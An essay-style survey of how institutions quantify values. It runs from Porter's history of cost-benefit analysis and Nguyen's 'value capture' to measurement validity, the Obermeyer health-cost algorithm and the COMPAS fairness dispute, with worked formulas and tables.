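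Porter's best evidence comes from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. Members of Congress wanted projects for their own districts, so for a long time they did not examine its calculations closely. From 1936 the law allowed flood-control projects only if the Corps found that the benefits exceeded the costs. Electricity companies disliked public dams and railways disliked canals, so both sent people to the hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated freight traffic or chosen its interest rates. They rarely won, but they made it hard for the Corps to defend its discretion.

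The Corps had more serious trouble with a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation. Both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice depended on whether flood control or irrigation would bring greater benefits. Each agency measured benefits in its own way, and the results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods then seemed like the only way to avoid another such fight. Academic economists did more and more of the calculations, and both agencies gave up some of their freedom to plan.

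Judgement disappears gradually in this story. An official under attack defends herself with a calculation. Her opponents attack the calculation, so she has to write down the rules behind it. Any departure from those rules then looks like favouritism, even if she has a good reason for it. American accountants lost their discretion in the same way. In the 1920s and 1930s their leaders argued that figures mislead without expert interpretation, but regulators wanted standard categories and largely got them. An auditor who thinks a healthy-looking company is close to bankruptcy can rarely say so in the printed accounts.

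Porter also gives a good argument for rules. Suppose a tax authority asked everyone to contribute a fair share. People would plead hardship or point to what they had already done for society. If experts set each person's bill instead, the bills would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect the experts of abusing their power. A rule protects people from an assessor's likes and dislikes. The Corps's calculations likewise replaced much patronage as well as engineering judgement. Studies that compare formulas with officials can test which leads to better decisions.

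Distrust explains why an office adopts a formula, but not which one it chooses. A council could protect itself from accusations of favouritism equally well with a formula based on hospital visits or one based on evictions. If Porter is right, many objectives exist because officials needed a defence, which is a reason to doubt that they express a philosophy of the good life.

In *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from his 2026 book *The Score*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen adds that the defence often hides a value judgement. Somebody makes a subjective choice at the start, and so much correct arithmetic follows that people forget the choice. One of his examples, taken from Porter, is a 1948 analysis of spending on American national parks. It valued the recreation from a visit at 12.5 cents a day, a figure with no objective basis.

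The discount rate, r, sets how much less a future gain counts than a present one. Suppose a factory costs $1,000 now and returns $1,100 in a year. The return is worth 1,100/(1 + r) today, or about $1,048 if r is 5 per cent and $917 if r is 20 per cent. The investment is worthwhile only if r is below 10 per cent. Taking r from market interest rates, as some economists would, still requires someone to decide that markets should settle how much the future matters.

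### Putting unlike things on one scale

Pricing a day in the woods so that an analyst can add it to a hotel's profits is an example of commensuration, which expresses different qualities on a common scale and so turns differences of kind into differences of amount. In 1998, the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens proposed that their discipline study it as a social process in its own right. Commensuration makes large amounts of information manageable, and it also gives power to whoever sets the scale. Calling something incommensurable can therefore be a political way to keep it from being bargained over.

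Espeland had studied such a case in Arizona, where the federal government planned a dam that would have flooded most of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. The Yavapai refused to sell, because they regarded the land as part of who they were and would not put a price on it. The government dropped the dam in 1981. But in Espeland's account, numbers also helped to expose neglect. Government planners had scored the dam against its alternatives on many criteria, and this made them consider the Yavapai's losses, which the dam's older supporters had ignored.

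Philosophers disagree about whether any values are impossible to compare. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some are. He called two options incommensurable if neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Someone may think that a career as a lawyer is neither better nor worse than a career as a clarinettist. If the two were equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice, and often it doesn't seem to. Raz also thought that refusing certain comparisons is part of having certain goods. Being a friend, for example, involves refusing to name a price for giving up the friendship.

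Ruth Chang accepts that many goods share no unit of measurement but denies that this makes them incomparable. Mozart was plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor, and we can imagine that sculptor improving little by little until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no single small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Neither is better, and they are not equal, because a slight improvement to one would not make him better than the other. She therefore says they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. John Broome thinks that "more creative than" is merely vague in such cases, as "bald" is. Chang's argument looks rather like the old puzzle about how many hairs a man can lose before he is bald.

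No single score can represent what Raz or Chang describes. Suppose the council thinks that neither Ana nor Ben has the stronger claim to a place, and that one more point of eviction risk for Ana would not change this. No score that rises with risk can match that judgment. If Ana and Ben have equal scores, the extra point puts Ana ahead. If their scores differ, one of them is already ahead. The council could treat gaps of less than five points as ties and draw lots. But then an applicant on 64 would tie with one on 60 and one on 68, who would not tie with each other, so officials would still need a rule about who enters the draw.

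Refusing to compare also harms people. If nobody will weigh eviction against illness, the city's places may go to whoever applied first or complained most. In 1996 Tammy Tengs and John Graham examined 185 American life-saving measures and estimated that spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year. Lisa Heinzerling and Frank Ackerman objected that many of the measures had never come into force, so the estimate was not a count of actual deaths. But the case for comparing doesn't depend on the total. If one programme saves a life for $1 million and another for $10 million, an agency that declines to compare them will probably let some people die whom it had the money to save.

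### What people do once the number exists

People often change their behaviour when they learn how they are being measured. Espeland and Sauder (2007) call this reactivity, and *Rankings and Reactivity* examines it in American law schools, which the magazine U.S. News & World Report has ranked since the late 1980s. They identified two mechanisms. One is the self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a school that drops in the ranking attracts fewer good applicants, so its figures are worse the next year and it may drop again. The other is commensuration, which means measuring different things on a single scale. The magazine applied one formula to every school, including those that existed mainly to train lawyers for public service.

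Law schools used to pursue different missions, and students had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. By Espeland and Sauder's account, most schools have since reorganised themselves around entrants' grades and test scores and graduates' employment, the figures that matter most in the ranking formula. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes schools greeting the annual results with anything from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings. *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), an interview, discusses staff whose colleagues had lost their jobs over poor numbers, and candidates for dean who had to explain what they would do about the rankings.

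Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and deans may find it convenient to blame the rankings. But many interviewees had worked in law schools before the rankings existed and could compare the two periods. The same research also contains evidence in the rankings' favour. Deans tried to resist them and failed because they could not control where applicants chose to go. Espeland calls this a reversal of power, since applicants had been among the least powerful people in the system. The rankings also gave applicants with no lawyers in the family a source of information that did not depend on personal connections.

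Yale and Harvard stopped supplying their law schools' data in 2022, and others followed, but U.S. News continued to rank them. Its rankings can change even when the schools have not. Wooten's *Many Western New York high schools plunge in U.S. News rankings* (2026) reports that several leading high schools there fell thousands of places in September 2026 because the state had not allowed the release of data on Advanced Placement, a programme of university-level courses and exams. That month MIT also replaced Princeton, which had topped the university ranking for 15 years. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton loses No. 1 spot on U.S. News ranking after 15 years* (2026) reports that this followed the introduction of a factor called "earnings by major". People can reasonably disagree about whether graduates' pay is part of what makes a university the best. Moody found in *How Colleges Spin Rankings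 Outcomes* (2026) that colleges put out press releases celebrating their results even when their rank had fallen.

Two well-known laws describe how measures become less reliable when they are used to control or decide things. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase. In 1976 the psychologist Donald Campbell made the broader claim that the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it will be to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

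Suppose that warning letters from landlords predict eviction well, so the city offers a place to anyone who has received three. Some tenants will ask friendly landlords for letters, and the letters will predict eviction less well, as Goodhart's law implies. Now suppose the city judges caseworkers by the number of court evictions, and they respond by persuading tenants to leave before the hearing. The figures improve, but tenants still lose their homes and the caseworkers do their jobs worse, as the second half of Campbell's law describes. Both laws describe tendencies but give no rate. A measure that nobody can easily alter, such as an applicant's age, should lose much less of its predictive value than one that depends on a letter.

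### Value capture

In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) defines the term by three conditions: someone has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; an institution or other setting presents a simplified version of them, often a number; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate the person's decisions. Nguyen is more interested in people who come to want a higher rank for itself than in a dean who resents a ranking but chases it anyway, since she still has her own values. He gives the example of two friends of a relative, who spent a European holiday refusing operas and dinners because these would not add to their Fitbit step counts. Groups can also be captured, as when the United Nations published its Human Development Index with a long warning that it oversimplified quality of life, and governments ignored the warning and competed to rise in the index, although no reward depended on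 it.

A person can use a number as a rough guide without value capture. A student who wants to practise immigration law may consider a school's rank because a high rank will help her career, then choose a lower-ranked school that teaches immigration law better. She is captured if she simply goes to the highest-ranked school that will take her.

Nguyen's argument that capture is harmful has roughly five steps:

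1. People's lives go better when they can adjust their goals in the light of experience.
2. Large institutions need measures that people with little shared background can understand and combine, and such measures leave out context.
3. A person who adopts one of these measures cannot adjust it.
4. The measures are attractive anyway, because they are easy to trust and make decisions easy to justify.
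5. People therefore tend to adopt them, and their lives tend to go worse as a result, even if they adopted them willingly.

Nguyen takes the idea about adjusting goals from the philosopher Elijah Millgram, who thinks we learn what to value by trying it. When Nguyen began rock climbing, he chased harder grades, as many climbers do, and was miserable. He then looked for elegant routes and tried to climb them gracefully, and he flourished. Someone else might flourish by chasing grades, and Nguyen could not have learned from any standard measure which kind of climber he was.

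He illustrates the loss of context with an example from Porter. The English once measured land in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big one was. A distant official can check an acre, but if a king gives each of his soldiers ten acres, one may get enough to live on while another gets a bog. University grades involve the same trade-off. A teacher's written comments can address what a particular student is trying to do, but an admissions officer can't sort thousands of comments in a spreadsheet.

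Officials and citizens prefer such measures partly because numbers are familiar, and people tend to believe what they can process easily. With a shared number, they also don't have to explain themselves. This preference can greatly affect public decisions. In *The Limits of Data*, Nguyen (2024) gives the example of a proposed overpass. Its supporters can easily produce data on traffic and commuting times, but its opponents will struggle to find data on the beauty of the city or the effect of dividing a neighbourhood, so these matters begin to drop out of the discussion.

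Someone who adopts an institution's metric as her own goal has, in Nguyen's phrase, outsourced the process of deliberating about her values. He compares this to clicking "agree" on a phone's licence terms, which she can only accept or refuse as a whole. He argues that values people work out for themselves fit them better, and that consenting to a value that fits badly doesn't make it fit any better. He doesn't rest his case on autonomy, because he has tried that argument and found it hard to reconcile with the fact that everyone gets values from other people.

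Nguyen's account faces another objection. He treats boredom and misery as signs that a person's values fit poorly, yet he concedes that someone whose values have been captured can be energetic and wholehearted, like a businessman who cares only about money. Judged by his experience, that man's values fit him well. Nguyen could reply that the man would have been even happier with goals he never explored, though this is hard to check. He could also reply that some things are good for people whether or not they miss them, but that is an objective list theory, which is as contested as its rivals. The size of the problem is also uncertain, because Espeland and Sauder drew on students' online discussions, and students who discuss rankings online may care about them more than others do.

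Still, unlike the strong claim, value capture explains how a number can come to express an idea of success that none of its makers held. Once students mean "highest-ranked" when they say "best", the ranking functions as an ideal, whatever the magazine's staff intended. The explanation is more limited in the city's case, because applicants who never see their scores can't adopt them as goals. But caseworkers might over time come to think of a deserving applicant as one who scores above 0.62.

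### Bad metrics and metrics as such

A better metric would resolve some of these complaints. The New York schools would regain their places if the magazine had the missing data, and an analyst who thinks 12.5 cents is too little for a day in a national park can propose another figure. Nguyen mentions a student who suggested measuring health by weight loss, which is a poor measure because many people lose weight when they are ill.

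Such repairs don't answer the objection to metrics in general. Nguyen thinks no institutional metric is likely to be a good personal goal, because it has to stay the same for everyone to be useful to the institution. Letting the people concerned design the metric doesn't solve this. When humanities staff at his university agreed on targets for defending their departments, they chose more posts and a more diverse staff, and left out creativity because they had no way to track it over the years. The commentator Stephen Downes replies that context is lost only when someone aggregates data from many people, and that data about one person in one setting can keep it. That is true of Ana's file, but the city has to compare it with 999 others, so Nguyen's trade-off applies again.

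His conclusion is more moderate than his examples suggest. He favours "value federalism", in which people pursue some goals, such as vaccination and lower carbon emissions, through shared numerical targets, and keep others, such as fitness or family life, to themselves or their communities. He thinks large-scale data work best for things that vary little between settings, can be counted mechanically and involve no value decision, such as whether an antibiotic kills bacteria. Court evictions meet the first two conditions reasonably well. Using them to measure need involves a value decision, so his argument applies less to counting evictions than to forgetting that the count is only a proxy for need.

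### Extending the argument to AI

Programs that learn from institutional data are likely to miss what the data leaves out. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of software that predicts student success by graduation rates, which leave out growth in curiosity or creativity. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, describes AI optimisation as value capture "at machine speed and civilizational scale". She compares it to German scientific forestry, in which foresters planted trees in neat rows for timber and cleared the undergrowth. Yields rose for generations before the soil deteriorated and the forests began to die.

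The comparison identifies one real danger, that an optimiser will keep pursuing its target long after the target has stopped matching what people cared about. But by Nguyen's definition only someone with rich or developing values can be captured, and a graduation model has no such values. Those captured would have to be the university staff who run the model or the students subject to it, and Schmer-Galunder's article is a conceptual review that does not measure the effects on either group.

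She also objects that optimisation assumes more is always better, whereas courage, for instance, is a matter of the right amount. But an objective can target a particular amount. A designer who wants 5 units of something can maximise −(x − 5)², which is highest when x = 5 and falls on either side. It is harder to answer her point that the right amount differs with the person and the occasion. The designer would then need a separate figure for each case from someone who knows it well, much as the king's officials needed a local farmer to tell them the size of a hide.

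## When a metric misses what it was meant to measure, is that an error or a value judgement?

Suppose an auditor finds that the city's support programme has missed dozens of people who were badly off, including the pensioner who cannot heat her flat. The analysts might admit that eviction was a poor measure of need and look for a better one. A critic might reply that they had measured just what the council cared about, which was housing. The city needs better data if the analysts are right, but a political argument if the critic is right.

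### Measurement models

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2021) offer an approach from psychology, education research and political science for telling errors from value judgements. Researchers in those fields start with a construct and operationalise it by choosing observable quantities and stating how these relate to the construct. The resulting measurement model rests on assumptions that may be false. Jacobs and Wallach trace many of the harms blamed on algorithms to a mismatch between a construct and its operationalisation.

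Even measuring a person's height requires a model. If h is her true height, the nth reading is ĥₙ = h + εₙ, where εₙ is an error. When the errors average zero, the mean of many readings approaches h. But on dating websites both men and women overstate their height, and men do so more often and by more. Another million profiles would not remove that error. Similarly, if some tenants tend to leave before a hearing, ten more years of court records would still understate their risk.

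A measure is reliable if it gives similar results when the construct has not changed. Jacobs and Wallach mention a New York teacher whose effectiveness score rose from 6 out of 100 to 96 in a year. They also discuss Universal Credit, a British benefit that calculated monthly income from the wages received within a one-month window. Human Rights Watch found that someone paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month, and so receive too little. This was plainly an error, because nobody disagreed about what a monthly wage is.

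A measure is valid to the extent that it means what its users take it to mean.

| Aspect of validity | What one asks | A check the city could make |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | List what need includes and see what eviction leaves out |
| Convergent | Does it agree with well-tested measures of the same construct? | Compare the scores of 200 applicants with full assessments by caseworkers |
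| Discriminant | Does it follow some other construct too closely? | See whether the scores do little more than separate tenants from owners |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes that the analysts did not build in? | See whether high scorers later fall into debt more often |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Find out who lost a place, and whether landlords changed their behaviour |

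The last of these comes from the psychologist Samuel Messick, who thought that the consequences of using a measure bear on its validity. Jacobs and Wallach agree, and say that people should not use measurements if the results would compromise values they want to uphold. A builder who fits a kitchen worktop to the standing height of someone who uses a wheelchair has chosen the wrong height to measure, however accurate the measurement. We can reasonably call the measurement invalid for its purpose, but this puts a value judgement inside the definition of validity. Showing that a measure is invalid in this sense therefore does not show that anybody made a technical error.

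### Disputes about measures and disputes about values

When people agree on what a construct means but disagree about how to measure it, evidence can help them. Jacobs and Wallach argue that people who understand the construct itself differently are disagreeing about values, and should say so openly. Otherwise they conduct the argument in mathematics, and the people the system affects cannot easily join in. For example, some computer scientists think a fair system must treat similar individuals similarly, while others think it must treat groups, such as men and women, similarly. Much of their debate concerns how far each person's own experience should count, though it looks like a dispute over formulas.

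Two analysts in the city might disagree about whether court evictions show well enough who loses a home. They could test this by following 300 tenants and counting how many left without a hearing. No such study would settle a disagreement about whether need means only the risk of homelessness or also includes cold and loneliness.

Universal Credit's pay dates are clearly an error, but the financial-aid leveraging that Passi and Barocas describe clearly reflects a value judgement. A university takes a $20,000 scholarship, enough to cover a poor student's tuition, and splits it into four $5,000 discounts for richer applicants who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, so the university gains $240,000 over four years. Its predictions of who will accept may be excellent, and better data would only make the practice more profitable, so anyone who objects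 to it has to object to the goal.

### Health spending as a proxy for need

An American health-care algorithm is harder to classify. US hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals and insurers use commercial risk scores to help decide who gets in. In 2019, the industry estimated that such tools covered about 200 million people a year.

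Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used algorithms for selecting patients for a care programme. A large academic hospital gave them the algorithm's scores and input data and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely obtain. They studied primary care patients from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

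The manufacturer had left race out of the data and trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. Its predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. At the median score, costs that year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

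The gap arose because people can be ill without getting treatment. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, although everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues point to likely reasons including transport, jobs that are hard to leave for an appointment, distrust of the health system and the way some doctors treat Black patients. An accurate forecast of spending therefore had to understate how ill Black patients were. A test of predictive validity, which compares the scores with health records, revealed this, but a test of how accurately the scores predicted spending could not have.

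### Two estimates of the effect

To measure the disparity, Obermeyer and colleagues first ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The second figure came from this procedure rather than a new model, and the procedure relies on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a working model has to predict.

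They then trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data, changing only the target variable, and tested them on the remaining third. "Avoidable costs" here means the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target variable | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
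| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is close to the test needed for the middle claim, since the objective changes while the patients and the size of the selected group stay fixed. Moving from the first model to the third nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the selected group. That group then accounts for about a quarter less of the hospital's costs and about 40 per cent more of its patients' chronic conditions. All three models predicted reasonably well, so the hospital could not have chosen between them on accuracy alone.

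### A mistake or a choice

There is a strong case that using cost was a mistake. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, and it ranked many of them wrongly. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) attributes the choice to a fundamental misunderstanding of how costs relate to needs in a system with racial disparities.

Nobody needs a theory of health to see the problem. A person who wants to help the sickest patients will stop using spending to identify them after learning that some of them get less treatment.

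The manufacturer reacted in much this way. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded that such biases "are fixable" without any new statistical technique. When their account ended in October 2019, both sides still hoped to include the improvements in a later version.

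The other reading is that spending was what mattered to the buyers. Obermeyer and colleagues themselves call cost a reasonable choice, because the programme existed partly to save money. The patients were in risk-based contracts, under which a hospital typically loses money if care costs more than expected. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. If the purpose was to save money, the score measured roughly the right thing.

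Definitions of validity do not decide between these readings, because someone has to settle a model's purpose before anyone can check its validity. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2023), in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, treat validity as a precondition for values such as fairness, and call a model valid if it closely reflects the concept its designer intends to measure. By that definition, a model that closely reflects cost is valid if its designer intended to measure cost. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) makes a similar point about insurance, where a forecast of spending can help set prices but may be the wrong way to find people who would benefit from more care.

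Yet total cost was a doubtful target even for a hospital that cared only about money. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. Avoidable costs would have suited that purpose better, and using them as the target raised the Black share from 14.1 to 21.0 per cent. The further rise to 26.7 per cent came from counting illness whether or not it led to an emergency bill. So a little over half of the difference between the first and third models looks like an error whether or not the hospital cared only about money. Whether the rest was an error depends on what the hospital wanted. The split is rough, because the programme cannot prevent every emergency.

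An error can also become a choice once people know about it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) separates constructs that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are hard to measure only for practical reasons, such as detailed health needs. A hospital could pay nurses to assess far more of its patients. If it knows that spending is a misleading measure of health needs and keeps using it because the insurance claims are already on file, it has decided that finding the sickest patients is not worth the expense.

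None of this shows that anyone thought Black patients' health mattered less, so it is weak evidence for the strong claim. But the manufacturer's revised target still included cost, and someone had to decide how much weight to give it.

### What need means without cost

Suppose a hospital drops cost altogether, has perfect records and has one place left. The figures below are invented.

| Patient | Chronic conditions now | Expected emergencies next year without the programme | With the programme | Prevented |
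|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Dev | 4 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Ewa | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Carla is the most ill now. Dev faces the worst year, with the highest expected number of emergencies without the programme, E[Y(0) | X], where Y is the number of emergencies. Ewa would gain the most from the programme, because it would prevent the highest expected number of emergencies for her, E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X]. Every figure is correct by assumption, so we cannot choose between them by measuring better. Even "most ill" involves a judgement, because a simple count of conditions gives kidney failure and an underactive thyroid one point each.

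Health systems usually avoid this choice by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, as Obermeyer and colleagues note. Researchers can test that assumption. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a trial in which a mental health centre randomly assigned people to be eligible for extra outreach or to receive only the existing service. The centre chose people for outreach from several tiers of predicted risk so that the researchers could see which tier benefited most.

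*Bridging the gap* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public agencies estimate the effects of their decisions in this way, and not only people's risks. This would correct a hospital that wrongly believed Dev would benefit most, but it would not settle whether the hospital should prefer Ewa, who gains more, or Dev, who will be worse off without help. The paper accepts that such aims have to come from outside the model, often from political compromises that are hard to write down as an objective.

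### How teams settle on a construct

Measuring a construct badly is easiest to distinguish from choosing a different one when somebody has fixed the construct in advance. Nobody had done that in the car-loan project that Passi and Barocas observed. The manager's underlying worry was that dealers would stop buying the company's leads, and the team changed its measure of "quality" from dealers' decisions to credit scores.

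Practical obstacles also shaped the new measure. The company had credit scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and American law prevented it from obtaining exact scores without people's consent. It relied instead on ranges, which its suppliers drew differently. One might report 476–525 and another 451–500. The team used a single cut-off at 500, which came from market analysis and word of mouth, so it didn't have to reconcile most of the ranges. When the model failed, a business analyst blamed the difficulty of telling low scores apart. By then he was judging the project by its latest definition of quality rather than its original one.

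Passi and Barocas conclude that quality was a product of how the team defined and measured it, and did not exist in advance. This goes a little too far, since dealers did finance some people and refuse others, and the team could have been wrong about whom they financed. But the conclusion does explain why nobody could say whether the credit score was a poor measure of the old construct or a good measure of a new one.

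The data scientists whom Guerdan and colleagues interviewed were more flexible about validity than about accuracy. One required an AUC of at least 0.7 before going ahead. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Validity has no single number like this, so it is easier to compromise on. Another interviewee's team built a program to mark school essays from one to six and judged it by the most common accuracy measure in the field. The resulting model never awarded a six, although the team presumably believed that some children deserved one. Some students wrote dozens of versions of an essay trying to get a six.

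### Recent tests of validity

Some of these problems can be detected before anyone uses a model, but noticing a problem does not guarantee that it will be fixed. When Zhang and Coston asked newer language models for child-welfare prediction code without giving guidance, 57 per cent of the responses mentioned in their text that past interventions had affected the recorded outcomes, but included code that did not adequately account for this.

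*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) turns discriminant validity into a statistical test. An analyst names the outcomes that a model may properly predict and one that it should not, such as race. The analyst then recalibrates the model's scores for each outcome, calculates the prediction errors and checks whether they are reliably larger for the improper outcome. The model passes if they are. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

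Coston tried this on American law school records, with a model that used test scores and earlier grades to predict first-year grades. The model passed for gender but not for race, which it predicted best for 91 per cent of people. A version trained to conceal race also failed. The 91 per cent is less striking than it seems because the data record 93 per cent of these people as white. A model that gave everyone the same score would, after calibration, have an average logarithmic loss of about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for above-median grades. The AUC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is, supports her concern better. It was 0.89 for race and only 0.63 for first-year grades.

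She also tested COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, on records from Broward County in Florida. She could not show that it predicted rearrest within two years better than it predicted whether a defendant was under 25 or was Black, though the result for race narrowly missed the threshold. When a model keeps failing the test, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting before they adjust the model. But a model can pass the test while predicting the wrong thing, because the analyst decides which outcomes are proper. Coston treated rearrest as proper only to illustrate the method, and she warns that it may be a poor proxy for crime.

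## What do risk scores in courts, child protection and welfare count as harm?

Coston's warning about arrests applies well beyond the courts. Public agencies want to prevent harm, but officials cannot see much of it. The agencies' models therefore predict events that officials record, many of which are the officials' own decisions.

| System | Outcome it predicts | Harm on record | Harm left out |
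|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, in American courts | A new arrest within two years | Crimes that lead to an arrest, including some without victims | Crimes that lead to no arrest; the effects of detention |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in child protection | A child's removal from home within two years | Danger serious enough to persuade a court | Abuse that nobody reports; the effects of investigation and removal |
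| Fraud models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam | Irregularities that investigators would find in a benefit claim | Public money paid in error | The intrusion of an investigation; people who get less than they are due |

### Arrest and detention

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a set of risk scores that American courts and probation services have used to help decide whom to detain, supervise or release. The company Northpointe, which renamed itself Equivant in 2017, developed the scores in 1998. The best-known COMPAS scale runs from 1 to 10 and predicts a new arrest within two years.

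This target variable counts someone who commits an unreported assault as a success and someone arrested by mistake as a failure. It also treats an arrest for drug possession the same as one for robbery. A court could ask for predictions of arrests for violent crimes only, but these have problems too. In a 2021 study of police records of violent incidents in 16 states, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues found that Black and white offenders had different chances of arrest, and that which group was more likely to be arrested depended on the crime.

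Detention before trial also does harm. In 2018 Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who happened to come before stricter or more lenient bail judges. Detention made people more likely to plead guilty and less likely to have a formal job three or four years later. The COMPAS target does not count these effects. If a court detains a woman who would never have offended again, and she loses her job and flat, her file two years later shows no new arrest, just like the file of someone for whom everything went well.

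A judge can weigh that loss herself. The threshold rule for visits to tenants would not work here, because it assumes that correct decisions do no harm, and detention also harms people who would have reoffended. Suppose detention does harm D to anyone detained, and always prevents a new offence that would do harm H. Detaining someone with probability p of offending is then worthwhile only if p × H > D, or p > D/H. A court that thinks a spell in jail is half as bad as the offence should require a probability above 0.5. For a petty offence, D may exceed H, and then no probability is high enough.

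### The dispute about fairness

In May 2016 Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, a study of COMPAS risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. Among defendants with no new offence on record after two years, 45 per cent of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of Black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. In ProPublica's figures, 63 per cent of Black defendants with a medium or high score reoffended, as did 59 per cent of white defendants with such a score.

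Both sides calculated correctly, and their figures are compatible because the two groups had different rates of recorded reoffending, at 51 per cent for the Black defendants and 39 per cent for the white defendants. The effect is easier to see with a wider gap. Suppose that 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B reoffend. In both groups, a score flags 70 per cent of the people who reoffend, and 60 per cent of the people it flags reoffend.

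| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 600 | 600 |
| Reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 210 | 84 |
| Everyone flagged | 350 | 140 |
| False alarms | 140 | 56 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 480 |
| False alarms as a share of those who do not reoffend | 47% | 12% |

Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and PPV the share of flags that are right. In a group of N people, the score correctly flags (1 − FNR) × p × N of them. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones on average. Dividing the false flags by the (1 − p) × N people who do not reoffend gives the false-alarm rate, FPR:

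FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The false-alarm rate is 1 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 0.47, for group A and 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.7, or 0.12, for group B, and the two differ only because p does. If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that makes some false alarms and catches some reoffenders cannot have the same PPV, FNR and FPR in both. The designers could raise group B's false-alarm rate to 47 per cent while still catching 70 per cent of its reoffenders, but then only 27 per cent of the flags in group B would be correct.

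Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that, for example, 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. People who do not reoffend should have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who do reoffend should have the same average score, y, in both groups. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, calibration makes the group's average score equal to p, so (1 − p)x + py = p. For group A, where p is 0.5, that means y = 1 − x, and for group B, where p is 0.2, it means y = 1 − 4x. Both equations hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. Unless prediction is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate, designers have to give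 up at least one of the three conditions.

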